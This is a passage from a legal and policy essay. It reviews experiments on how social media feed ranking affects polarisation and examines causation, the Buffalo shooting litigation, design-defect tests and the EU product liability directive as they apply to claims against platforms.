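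The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, in which Stray and colleagues narrowed the gap between the parties by about 1.5 points, gives a better estimate of the cost. From September 2024 to February 2025, 9,386 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer saw either the platform's normal ranking or one of five alternatives produced by a browser extension. Two alternatives moved constructive posts up, and one of those also moved insults and outrage down. The other three added news from reliable sources, posts likely to appeal to both parties, or posts that went against political stereotypes.

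Taken together, the alternatives lowered an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. Two had a significant effect on their own, of about 0.04 standard deviations each. One added news, and the other moved constructive posts up and hostile posts down. Moving constructive posts up without moving hostile ones down had no significant effect, though the difference between this version and the one that did both was too small to be sure of.

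Average time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. A company that says it can't reduce hostility without losing its audience would have to explain the result for X. However, users reported slightly worse experiences, and some of the added content may have replaced posts they valued.

Two other results of the experiment are less helpful to claimants. Part of the narrower gap came from people feeling less warm towards their own party rather than less hostile to the other one. Stray and colleagues also found no significant effect on support for partisan violence, the outcome closest to the injuries people sue over.

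Adding news from reliable sources to the feed made people slightly less polarised, which supports the argument that a better design was available. The added news might have done this even if the original feed had no effect on them, so the experiment does not show that the original feed did harm, or how much of a person's hostility it produced.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, Nature, 2026) compared the ranked "For you" feed and the chronological "Following" feed that X let its users choose between in 2023. Between July and September that year, the researchers paid American users to stay on one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished. About a quarter of them had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching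 the algorithm on as well as off.

Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it.

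The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm changes whom people follow. It showed users 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations than the chronological feed did. People who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists, and they would keep seeing those accounts' posts even if they later returned to the chronological feed. People who choose a chronological feed may also differ in ways the survey did not measure, and react more strongly.

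Switching the algorithm on or off had no effect on affective polarisation. On a measure combining affective polarisation with partisanship, the estimated effects were −0.004 standard deviations for switching it on and 0.002 for switching it off. The experiment is the best evidence that a company's own algorithm changed people's politics, but it is also evidence that the algorithm did not make them more hostile to the other side, at least over seven weeks.

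A claimant could argue that the feed caused issue polarisation instead. The effects seem to have come mostly from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats barely moved, which would push the parties' supporters further apart on policy. The researchers caution that the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. The claimant would also have to show that engagement weights caused the shift, but the experiment tested X's whole ranking system, which in 2023 included a boost for paying subscribers. A feed that moves opinion in one direction is also easier for its owner to defend as editorial expression.

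### Short sessions on an imitation of YouTube

Researchers can't change YouTube's recommendations, so for *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube, with real videos and recommendations from the platform. They ran four experiments between 2021 and 2024, one on gun control and three on the minimum wage, with 8,883 Americans in total.

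In the first three experiments, participants watched up to five videos. After the first, they chose each video from four recommendations. For some participants, two of the four took the same side as the video they had just seen, and for the rest, three did. Sessions averaged 23 minutes. The one-sided recommendations raised the share of like-minded videos people watched by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives.

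The video recommendations barely changed what people thought. The researchers scored policy opinions from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and the design could reliably detect shifts as small as 0.02 to 0.04. Most results were indistinguishable from zero. In one of the three experiments, conservatives became 0.03 more conservative, and moderates who had started with a conservative video became 0.05 more conservative. The recommendations had no consistent effect on affective polarisation.

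The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", in which each video is more extreme than the last. Participants watched a fixed sequence on the minimum wage that either grew more extreme or stayed level, and the growing extremity made no difference. Moderates' opinions did depend on whether they watched liberal or conservative videos, so the survey could detect persuasion. Liu and colleagues also found no sign that YouTube's real recommendations on these subjects became more extreme from one video to the next.

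Google could use these results against a claim that an evening on YouTube turns ordinary viewers into extremists. The results are much less useful against a claim about months of viewing, and Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on a small, vulnerable group. Their site also did not tailor recommendations to anyone's viewing history, and that tailoring is the part of YouTube's system that an individual claimant would most likely blame.

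### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What changed | For how long | Effect on feelings towards the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked feed replaced by a chronological one | 3 months | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less from like-minded sources | 3 months | None detected |
| Milli and colleagues | Ranked tweets against chronological ones | One survey | Worse about the other side by 0.17 standard deviations, just after reading |
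| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down, or added | 7 days | Other party 2.1 points warmer, or 2.5 colder |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched on or off | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Liu and colleagues | More one-sided recommendations | About 23 minutes | None consistently detected |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | Up to 6 months | Gap 1.5 points narrower |

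Length of exposure explains less than one might expect, since Piccardi and colleagues found an effect after a week and Guess and colleagues found none after three months. Short exposure is still a good reason to be cautious about the 23-minute sessions. No experiment has measured the effect of the years of use that most claimants would describe. The Facebook users in the 2020 studies had already used the platform for years before the researchers changed their feeds, and Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that three months of a different feed may not undo the effects of that use.

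What the researchers changed matters more. The experiments that changed feelings lasting beyond a single tweet altered the content of feeds directly, by moving hostile posts or promoting constructive ones. Those that detected nothing changed the source of posts, or replaced the whole ranking at once. A rough calculation suggests why. Piccardi and colleagues removed 91% of hostile posts and warmed feelings by 2.1 points. If the effect is proportional, a change of ranking that removed only a third of them would warm feelings by

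2.1 × (33 ÷ 91) ≈ 0.8 points

Most of these samples were too small to tell 0.8 points from zero. The findings are compatible if engagement ranking shows people more hostile posts, hostile posts make people colder, and the combined effect is too small for experiments on whole algorithms to detect reliably. However, the proportion of a third is invented, and nobody has measured both steps on the same people.

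Removing an algorithm may have different effects from adding one. Gauthier and colleagues offer this as a reason why the 2020 studies on Facebook and Instagram, which only removed the ranking, found no political effects. This plausibly explains their own results on policy opinions, but it does not support a claim about hostility, because they detected no change in affective polarisation from either adding or removing the algorithm. Piccardi and colleagues found effects of similar size whether they added hostile posts or removed them.

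All these experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals, so, like a company's A/B tests, they miss most of the effect on what people write. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect on polarisation if a platform changed everyone's feed, partly because less polarised people share less polarising content. They also note that they could not alter feeds on phones, where most people use social media. Milli and colleagues add that Twitter's ranking had already influenced whom their participants followed and what those accounts posted, so it had partly shaped even the chronological tweets.

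These are reasons to think that the experiments understate what a ranking system does to a society, but they are not measurements. A company could reply that people may get used to a new feed, or that authors would find other ways to attract attention. Neither side can measure the system-wide effect.

An average can also hide large changes in a few people. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues reviewed research on online misinformation and found that exposure to false and inflammatory content is generally low and concentrated in a narrow fringe of people with strong motives to seek it out. They dispute the view that social media is a primary cause of polarisation. Nyhan and colleagues looked for groups of Facebook users who reacted differently from the rest, and none of their 272 comparisons was significant. But a violent attacker may belong to a group far too small for any survey to detect.

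### Who controls the data

One way to measure the system-wide effect is to change the ranking for everyone in one region and compare that region with another, but only a platform can do this. According to Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization*, only platform owners have access to their algorithms, and they cooperate with researchers less and less often.

In the 2020 collaboration, Meta gave academics access to tens of thousands of consenting users and to data on what they saw. The lead academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, took no money from Meta, and registered their plans before they had the data. Meta could not block publication. But Facebook still decided how the ranked feed worked during the experiment, which led to the dispute over the emergency changes.

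Researchers who work without the platform avoid this dependence, but they rely on paid volunteers who will install a browser extension, which rules out phones. Gauthier and colleagues could observe which feed people were using for only a minority of their sample and relied on self-reports for the rest. Outside researchers also cannot tell if a company changes its algorithm during a study.

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, could let researchers carry out independent audits, according to Bagchi and colleagues, whom Kearns quotes. Until such audits happen, public evidence will lag behind the systems people use. For example, X replaced its ranking system in January 2026, after every experiment on X described here had ended.

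The best evidence about a particular feed is probably in the company's own A/B tests, which can cover millions of users, including those on phones.

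## From a measured effect to a particular injury

The experiments on feeds measure average effects across thousands of people, but a claimant has to prove what happened to one person. Courts distinguish between general causation, which is whether something can cause a type of harm, and specific causation, which is whether it caused this claimant's harm. A study of smokers can prove that smoking causes lung cancer without proving that a particular smoker's tumour came from cigarettes.

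Claimants have some evidence of general causation for political hostility, since Piccardi and colleagues made people about two points colder towards the other party by adding hostile posts to their feeds. They have very little evidence that feeds cause violence. Someone suing over an attack needs to show that the feed made the particular attacker more hostile and that this hostility led to the attack.

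### Turning a rate into a probability

A civil claimant must show that causation is more likely than not, which courts usually treat as a probability above one half. If the best evidence is a difference between two groups, an expert can convert it into a probability for one person by using the relative risk, the rate of an outcome among people exposed to something divided by the rate among people who were not:

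probability of causation = 1 − 1 ÷ relative risk

If 30 in every 1,000 exposed people fall ill, against 10 in every 1,000 others, the relative risk is 3. About 10 of the 30 would have fallen ill anyway, so the exposure accounts for the other 20, or two-thirds (1 − 1/3). At a relative risk of 2, half the cases would have happened anyway. The probability that the exposure caused a particular person's illness therefore exceeds one half only if the exposure more than doubles the risk.

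The Ninth Circuit applied this reasoning in 1995 in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*. Families blamed Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, for their children's birth defects. The judges excluded the families' experts, partly because none of those relying on population studies would say that the drug more than doubled the risk.

The effect on political hostility is far below that threshold. In a hypothetical example, a ranker raises the share of strongly hostile users from 20% to 22%. The relative risk is 1.1, so the chance that the ranker caused a given user's strong hostility is 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9%. Among a million users, 220,000 are strongly hostile, and 200,000 would have been without the ranker. The firm has made 20,000 people strongly hostile, yet if all 220,000 sued, each would lose, because the ranker probably made no difference to that person. A large randomised test could establish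 the figure of 20,000 beyond serious dispute without identifying any of those people.

If anything, the figures overstate the claimants' case. If users' answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40 points, the hypothetical firm's two-point shift would raise a 20% share to only about 21.4%.

### Where the formula misleads

The formula is only as reliable as the comparison behind it. Heavy users of a service may differ from light users in ways that also make them hostile, and a study that compares the two groups will then overstate the service's effect. A company's randomised A/B test avoids this problem.

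Even a perfect test measures only the average effect on its participants, and the claimant may not be average. Suppose that all 20,000 extra cases came from 50,000 very heavy users, of whom 10,000 would have been strongly hostile anyway. Then 30,000 of that group are hostile, the relative risk is 3, and each hostile user has a 67% chance of being hostile because of the ranker. A claimant in that group would meet the more-likely-than-not standard, so it is worth requesting a breakdown of the company's results by type of user in discovery. Such a group may not exist, however, and Nyhan and colleagues found no sign of one among Facebook users.

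The formula also counts only the net effect. If the ranker made 40,000 users strongly hostile and calmed 20,000 who would otherwise have been strongly hostile, the share of hostile users would still rise from 20% to 22%, but the ranker would be responsible for 40,000 of the 220,000, or 18%. The 9% is therefore a minimum. For the ranker to be responsible for more than half, however, it would have to calm more than 90,000 of the 200,000 people who would have been hostile without it, which is hard to believe of a feed that raised hostility overall.

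A subtler problem, as the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have argued since the 1980s, is that some exposures bring forward a harm that would have come anyway. If a user who was going to turn hostile in 2028 does so in 2026, a count at the end of 2028 shows no extra case, although the ranker caused two years of hostility. This matters a good deal for cancer, where an earlier death is plainly an injury, but less for someone suing over a single assault, unless the assault happened in those two years.

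Lawyers object to the threshold itself, because a firm would pay nobody at a relative risk of 1.9, although it caused 47% of the cases, and everybody at 2.1, including the 48% it had not harmed. Many courts are also uneasy about holding anyone liable on statistics alone, however high the probability. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a bus forced a Massachusetts woman off the road at night, and the defendant ran the only licensed bus line on that street. The state's highest court ruled that this was not enough to show the bus was the defendant's.

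New Jersey's supreme court took a middle course in *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992), a case about asbestos and colon cancer. It treated a relative risk of 2 as one piece of evidence rather than a threshold for proving causation, so an expert could also rely on a worker's heavy exposure and lack of other risk factors. This seems sensible, but it gives little help with hostility, because almost everyone has other risk factors for it, including family, friends, choice of news and an honest opinion of what the other political party has done.

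### Expert witnesses and the addiction trials

Experts usually prove specific causation by listing the possible causes of the claimant's condition and ruling out as many as they can. Before a jury hears this testimony, a judge decides whether the method is sound enough. Federal judges apply Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which since December 2023 has expressly required the side offering the expert to show that the testimony is more likely than not reliable. California judges apply a similar test from *Sargon v. University of Southern California* (2012), which lets them exclude speculation.

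In Los Angeles, Judge Kuhl let K.G.M.'s experts testify to the jury about causation. The "substantial factor" test helped K.G.M., because such a factor need not be the only cause or even the main one. Jurors could accept that abuse at home had damaged her and still find that the apps had made things worse. The federal trial of the states' claims ended in a settlement before anyone ruled on causation.

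An expert on polarisation would find it hard to follow the approach used in K.G.M.'s case. She had a recognised kind of illness, and both sides could test their explanations against her medical records. There are no comparable records of how a person came to dislike a political party. K.G.M.'s experts could also treat the time she spent on the apps as the harmful exposure, whereas an expert on polarisation would have to identify which posts caused the harm.

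### The Buffalo shooting

*Patterson v. Meta* involved both difficulties and a third, which was that someone else's crime had caused the injury. On 14 May 2022, 18-year-old Payton Gendron drove more than 200 miles to a supermarket in a mostly Black neighbourhood of Buffalo, New York, and shot dead ten Black people and wounded three others. He had planned the attack for months and believed in the Great Replacement, a conspiracy theory that non-white people are deliberately replacing white populations. He later said in court that he had acted out of hatred and had trusted the material he found online, according to WGAU's *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* (2026).

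Survivors and relatives of the dead brought four lawsuits against defendants including the owners of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Snapchat, Reddit, Discord, Twitch and 4chan. They alleged that some of the platforms had algorithms that fed Gendron a steady stream of racist and violent material, and that all of them had features that made their use compulsive, such as the "streaks" and "badges" that reward frequent users. They said his addiction isolated him and left him open to radicalisation. In March 2024 the trial judge, Paula Feroleto, refused to dismiss the claims.

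A state appeals court reversed that decision by three votes to two on 25 July 2025. In *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc*, Justice Lindley (2025) held that Section 230 and the First Amendment each protected the companies, then addressed causation. The families did not claim that Gendron would have murdered anyone if he had become addicted to "cooking tutorials or cat videos". The companies were immune from any claim about the racist posts, and a claim about addiction alone failed because compulsive scrolling does not ordinarily lead to mass murder and Gendron's crimes broke the chain of causation. Justice Lindley added in a footnote that the addiction cases the families relied on concerned harm to users, not harm by users to other people.

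The point about cat videos does not rule out addiction as a cause. It shows that the racist material was necessary, but the addiction was necessary too if Gendron would not have seen enough of that material without it. A claimant need only prove that the defendant's conduct was one necessary cause of the harm. But on that account the posts are still part of the explanation, which brings back the question of immunity.

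Justice Nowak, dissenting with one colleague, began by quoting what Gendron had written at two in the morning, "I'm a literal addict to my phone". He listed changes the companies could have made without altering anyone's posts, including a feed that ends, notices of time spent and an easier way to delete an account. He thought a jury should decide whether the failure to make them led to the shooting.

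The case then went to the state's highest court, the New York Court of Appeals. Its *Case Issue Statements* (2026) listed the case for argument on 15 September, and the first issue was whether social media platforms are products. The court ruled four to three for the companies on 23 November, but the majority decided the case on a different ground. *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (Goldman, 2026) describes an unsigned six-paragraph opinion that divides the defendants into two groups.

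The claims against Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan failed under Section 230 because the families did not identify which features of those services were addictive. The claims against Meta, Google and Reddit failed on proximate cause, the rule that a defendant is liable only for harms that follow naturally and foreseeably from its conduct. The majority considered Gendron's actions "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain as a matter of law". Reuters' *Social media companies not liable for Buffalo mass shooting* (2026) says the judges let stand a ruling that the companies were immune, which is right about the outcome but not about the reasoning for Meta, Google and Reddit.

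A footnote limits the decision to "the unusual facts of this case", in which the addictive features allegedly harmed the shooter and not the plaintiffs directly. A New York teenager suing over their own depression can therefore still make every argument. Goldman suspects that the majority added the footnote to win the vote of Judge Caitlin Halligan, who wrote separately. The companies would have lost without her vote.

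Judge Halligan agreed with the dissenters that the families had adequately alleged "tortiously designed addictive products", and had little doubt that someone could link a platform's design to young users' poor mental health. She also doubted that the court's main precedent on Section 230 settled how the statute applies to modern platforms. She parted from the dissenters over foreseeability, for four reasons:

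- Gendron had planned the attack painstakingly, and it was extraordinarily violent.
- She knew of no court that had found provocative content to be the proximate cause of a violent crime.
- If a correlation between using social media and some harmful act were enough, liability "would sweep broadly, to say the least".
- The families themselves accepted that content was a necessary link in the chain.

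The second reason proves less than the others, since courts have dismissed most such cases before anyone could gather evidence. The third is the most important for claims about polarisation. Judge Halligan's stated concern is how many people could sue, though Goldman reads it as a reminder that correlation is not causation. If her concern was the number of possible plaintiffs, a better study would not have satisfied her. Even if an experiment showed that a feed tripled the risk of violence, a court would still have to decide whether a company should answer for crimes its users choose to commit.

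Judge Jenny Rivera, writing for the three dissenters, would have let a jury decide whether the prevalence of mass shootings had put the companies on notice that their products could lead to one. She relied on Gendron's diary, in which he called himself an "addict" whose "mental health has seriously degraded". *Nallan v. Helmsley-Spear* (1980) gives her some support. In that case, the same court let a man shot in the lobby of a Manhattan office building put his claim against the owner to a jury, because earlier crimes in the building could have made another foreseeable. But those crimes had happened in the same building, and a company can know that mass shootings happen in America without knowing that its feed helps to produce them.

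Internal documents could fill that gap. If the hypothetical firm's security staff had written that its most hostile groups kept producing attackers, it would be harder to call an attack extraordinary. The Buffalo families never reached discovery, so nobody knows what the companies' files would have shown. Proof of intent also widens the range of harms a defendant must answer for, because under section 33 of the Restatement (Third), someone who intentionally causes physical harm is liable for it even if it was unlikely. Proving that the firm meant to make users hostile would not help the canvasser under this rule, because the firm must have intended the physical harm.

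### Claims that need no individual cause

A state doesn't have to identify any of the 20,000. If it proves deception, the court can impose a penalty for each violation. New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act allows up to $5,000 for each wilful violation, so the $375 million that the jury ordered Meta to pay implies at least 75,000 violations.

The total penalty depends heavily on what counts as one violation. If a firm falsely tells a million users in a state that its feed does not make them more hostile, a court could count one violation or a million. At $5,000 each, the penalty would be $5,000 or $5 billion. Judges have some discretion over the total, and the Constitution forbids excessive fines, but these penalties are still only loosely related to the harm. A company that has said nothing specific about polarisation may owe no penalty.

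Public nuisance fits a widespread harm better, because the state can ask for money to repair damage to the community as a whole, as New Mexico did when it won its $567 million fund. In such a claim, the 20,000 extra cases would be the state's best evidence. But courts disagree about how far nuisance extends beyond its origins in blocked roads and polluted rivers. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. Ohio's supreme court barred similar claims by two counties against pharmacy chains in 2024. Both cases concerned addiction and death, and a state would have a harder time arguing that the public has a right not to be disliked. It would therefore need evidence of violence or threats, and no experiment on feeds has yet measured an effect on either.

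Under proportional liability, a defendant pays each claimant the full loss multiplied by the probability that the defendant caused it. In the invented example, each of the 220,000 hostile users would receive one-eleventh of their loss, and the firm would pay the equivalent of 20,000 full losses, the number it caused. In theory this gives a company the right incentive, because it pays for the harm it does and no more. Judge Jack Weinstein discussed a remedy along these lines in 1984, when he approved a $180 million settlement for Vietnam veterans exposed to the herbicide Agent Orange, but American courts have rarely imposed one.

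Market-share liability is the closest courts have come. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's supreme court let women whose mothers had taken the drug DES sue several of its makers, each of which would pay in proportion to its sales. New York adopted its own version in 1989. The women could identify the drug that had injured them but not the company that had made it. A victim of political violence usually knows which services the attacker used but can't show that any of them made a difference, which is a much larger gap in the proof.

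Proportional liability would also not lead courts to award damages for dislike, so in practice it would apply to attacks. If a feed raised the rate of attacks by a tenth, its owner would owe about 9% of the damages to the victims of every attack by one of its users, including the ten in every eleven attacks that would have happened without the feed. Judge Halligan's objection to the breadth of liability applies fully to that result.

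## Product liability without intent

A product liability claim depends on how the company built the product, so the claimant doesn't have to prove that the company intended to polarise users. The claimant still has to prove causation, as in any claim for damages, and usually also has to show that the company could have built a safer feed.

Product liability claims that do not require proof of intent take two forms. Under strict liability, which section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts set out in 1965, a seller is liable for an unreasonably dangerous product even if it took all possible care. A negligent design claim depends on whether a reasonable company, knowing what this one knew or should have known, would have released the product. The two often lead to the same result, because plaintiffs usually show that a design is dangerous by showing that a sensible designer would have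 chosen another.

### Two tests for a defective design

A design fails the consumer-expectations test if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test suits a car that rolls over at low speed. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's supreme court confined the test to cases where jurors can judge from everyday experience how safe the product ought to be.

An engagement-ranked feed fits that test poorly. Many users already expect politics online to be unpleasant. A claimant could argue that nobody expects a feed to change how they feel about their neighbours, but jurors have no everyday experience of a two-point shift on a feeling thermometer. The hypothetical firm with 100 million users had to survey 20,000 people to detect it.

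Courts usually judge complex designs by the risk-utility test, which weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. Under section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. Some states treat an alternative design as useful evidence but don't require one.

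California's rule is more generous to claimants. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious the danger was, how likely it was to cause injury, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for users.

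### Weighing an engagement-ranked feed

The first step is to estimate the harm. Suppose, as before, that the invented firm's feed leads to ten extra attacks a year. If each causes $5 million in losses, the annual harm is $50 million. The Restatement (Third) limits "harm" to injuries to people and property and the financial losses that follow from them, so public hostility and damage to the public sphere count only if they lead to such harm.

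The next step is to find an alternative. Claimants most often propose one of three.

| Alternative design | Effect on hostility | Effect on engagement | Effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | None detected on Facebook, Instagram or X | Much lower on Facebook and Instagram | More content from untrustworthy sources in the 2020 experiments |
| Ranking by users' stated preferences | Fewer hostile posts, but as many attacks on the other side | Not tested by Milli and colleagues | Higher, as users rate it |
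| Penalty on hostile posts | Other party about two points warmer after a week | No significant change, in a small sample | Slightly worse in the experiment by Stray and colleagues, which also promoted other posts |

A chronological feed is easy to describe and obviously feasible, but the experiments found no drop in hostility from it. A penalty on hostile posts has the best evidence behind it, although Section 230 makes it hard for American courts to require one, because the platform would have a duty to judge other people's posts. A lower weight on comments would be easier to require under Section 230, but none of the experiments tested whether it makes users less hostile.

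The last step is to compare the danger with the cost of removing it. Suppose that the firm earns $50 a year in advertising from each user, or $5 billion in total, and that a safer feed would reduce the time users spend on it, and therefore revenue, by 5%. The firm would lose $250 million a year to prevent $50 million of harm. If lost revenue counts as a cost, the engagement feed easily passes this test.

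Lost advertising revenue probably shouldn't count against a safer design, at least not in full. The commentary to section 2 of the Restatement (Third) excludes a fall in company earnings from the comparison of designs. The test concerns what a product does for its users, and advertising revenue benefits the seller. If profit counted, a dangerous design would be easier to justify the more money it made. The firm can reply that advertising pays for a free service. If it made up the loss by charging each user $2.50 a year, that would be like a higher price for a safer car, which the test does take into account. A firm that is already profitable enough might not have to charge users at all, so a claimant should ask for its accounts as well as its experiments.

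Even without counting the revenue, the firm could argue that the extra time on the service benefits users. If an average user spends 30 minutes a day on the service, 5% of that is about nine hours a year, or some 900 million hours across all users. Those hours would outweigh $50 million of harm if they were worth more than about five and a half cents each. But users who spend less time on the feed do something else instead, so the loss is only the difference in value between the two activities. That difference might be close to zero or even negative, as users' low ratings of Twitter's ranked political tweets suggest. The outcome therefore depends on whether users want to spend the extra time or the feed merely induces them to, which engagement figures can't show.

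New York's highest court faced a similar question in *Adamo v. Brown & Williamson* (2008). Smokers with lung cancer proposed cigarettes with less tar and nicotine as the safer design. They lost because they had not shown that smokers would find these cigarettes acceptable, and the court thought a cigarette's only function was to please the smoker. A company could use *Adamo* to argue that a feed must be useful if people stay on it. The objection, which also applied to the cigarettes, is that people may keep using a product because it is hard to give up.

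### Failure to warn

A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning. In California, a claimant who argues this must show, even under strict liability, that the danger was known or that the best scientific knowledge of the time would have revealed it. The hypothetical firm's own test would be strong evidence of this for hostility, but not for violence.

Warnings are a weak remedy for polarisation. A notice that the feed favours posts people react to, including hostile ones, might lead a few users to change their settings. It would not help the canvasser, who was attacked by somebody else and never saw the notice. The claimant must also show that a warning would have prevented the injury, and so must argue that a person angry enough to hit a canvasser would have heeded it. A teenager's parents are more likely to act on a warning, which is one reason the theory suits the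 addiction cases better.

### Whether a feed is a product

Strict liability applies only to products. The Restatement (Third) defines these as tangible goods sold commercially, together with things such as electricity that reach people in a similar way, and it excludes services. Companies say that a social network is a service or a means of conveying ideas, and courts have long excluded ideas too. The Ninth Circuit refused to treat the text of the mushroom encyclopedia in *Winter* as a product, although it noted that other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products and suggested that software might also be one.

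In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother whose son was murdered by a man released before trial sued over the software that scored the man's risk. The Third Circuit held that the software was not a product under New Jersey law because it was not sold commercially and its output was information to guide a judge. A score used to rank posts in a feed is also a kind of advice, but the company acts on it automatically and earns money from the result.

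The two courts handling the addiction cases in California took different approaches. In the federal litigation in 2023, Judge Gonzalez Rogers considered each alleged defect separately instead of deciding whether a whole platform was a product. She asked whether each defect resembled a feature of a physical product or was closer to ideas and expression. Missing parental controls, for example, could be a product defect because physical goods can have parental locks. But she had already held that Section 230 barred the claim about algorithms that promote addictive use, so she did not decide the question for ranking. A month earlier, in the state litigation, Judge Kuhl had dismissed the strict liability claims because the doctrine did not fit social media, but allowed negligence claims to proceed. K.G.M. won her verdict on negligence.

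New York law is less clear. In the Buffalo case, the lower appeals court held that platforms are not products, but the New York Court of Appeals left the question open in its November decision. Even so, the majority opinion refers to the companies' "product defects" in a passage Goldman quotes, and four of the seven judges thought the families had properly alleged badly designed products.

The arguments for treating a ranking system as a product are fairly good. One company writes it, supplies it to millions of people who can't inspect it, and is best placed to find and fix its dangers. One argument against it is that a feed can only make someone hostile through what they read, whereas a defective ladder hurts people whatever they are thinking.

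Whether a feed is a product matters less than the attention to the question might suggest, because negligence covers services too. If a feed is not a product, a claimant cannot rely on strict liability or, in California, on the rule that makes the company justify its design. The claimant then has to show that the company was careless, and the natural evidence for that is the company's internal research.

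### The European directive

European Union legislation has settled much of what American courts are still arguing about. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), numbered 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable without fault. It counts software as a product, whether on the user's device or in the cloud, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. It also covers free services that a company supplies commercially. The preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, so the directive separates ranking software from the posts it ranks, which is roughly the distinction American judges have been looking for.

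Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, judged by what the public at large may expect. Courts must consider, among other things, foreseeable use and whether the product can keep learning after its release. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. If a ranker has learned to promote hostile posts, the company therefore can't defend itself by arguing that it never instructed the ranker to do so. Warnings can't make a dangerous product safe. However, the existence of a better product doesn't prove a defect on its own, so a European claimant would have to do more than point to one of the alternatives in the table.

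Several rules help with proof:

- A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the case is so complex that the claimant faces excessive difficulty, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, once the claimant shows that they are likely. The company may rebut the presumption.
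- A company can escape liability if the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a firm gains nothing by never testing its feed for hostility.

The presumption about causation would not help most claims over hostility. In the earlier example, the chance that the ranker caused a given user's strong hostility was about 9%, too low to count as likely. Victims of violence might have stronger claims. The directive lets anyone injured sue, including bystanders, and it does not allow a court to reduce the manufacturer's liability because a third party's act also contributed to the damage. But it leaves much of the law of causation to national courts, which could still decide, as New York's did, that a planned massacre was too remote from a feed.

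The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data. Personal injury includes damage to psychological health if it is medically recognised, affects the victim's general state of health and could require treatment. A teenager's depression can qualify, but dislike of a political party can't because it is not an illness. Discrimination and invasions of privacy don't by themselves give rise to liability under the directive either.

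The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey. Facebook and YouTube have been on the market for many years, so a claimant would probably have to argue that a later update was a "substantial modification", which the directive treats as a new release. That generally requires a change in the product's performance, purpose or type that the company's first risk assessment had not foreseen and that creates or increases a danger. Replacing the whole ranking system might meet this test, but an ordinary adjustment of the weights probably would not.

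Each member state also has to write the directive into national law by 9 December, and many will be late. In late summer, Reed Smith counted only three of the 27 that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Another twelve had drafts, seven had taken only first steps and five had made no known public progress. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the governing coalition's press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) ("Comprehensive modernisation of product liability law"), so at least four parliaments have voted. Austria had finished consulting on a draft, but Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* ("New product liability") that the government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. Claimants in countries that miss the date will mostly have to rely on existing national law, because a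 directive binds governments and does not directly impose duties on companies.

The national laws will also differ. Reed Smith reports that Finland will deny companies the defence that a danger was undiscoverable, and that the Finnish and Swedish drafts may make the presumptions easier to obtain. It also warns that in many member states a company can't withhold its in-house lawyers' communications. European claimants may therefore see documents that an American company would keep from opposing parties.

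### What intent still adds

In a pure strict liability case, a judge may exclude evidence of what the company knew or wanted, because the only question is whether the product was defective. Claimants therefore usually add claims for negligence and punitive damages, which make that evidence relevant.

*Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981) shows that a company can owe punitive damages even when nobody claims it intended to injure anyone. A 13-year-old boy was severely burned when another car struck a Ford Pinto from behind and its fuel tank caught fire. Ford's crash tests had revealed the weakness, which it could have fixed for a few dollars a car. The jury awarded the boy about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, and the trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million. The appeals court upheld the reduced award because managers had known of the danger and put off the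 repair to save money.

Under the risk-utility test, a company is expected to weigh the cost of a fix against the injuries it would prevent, but jurors may be horrified to learn that it did. A memo that weighs a few points of hostility against a 5% loss in the time users spend on the platform might be a reasonable analysis of the design and still be the most damaging document in the trial.

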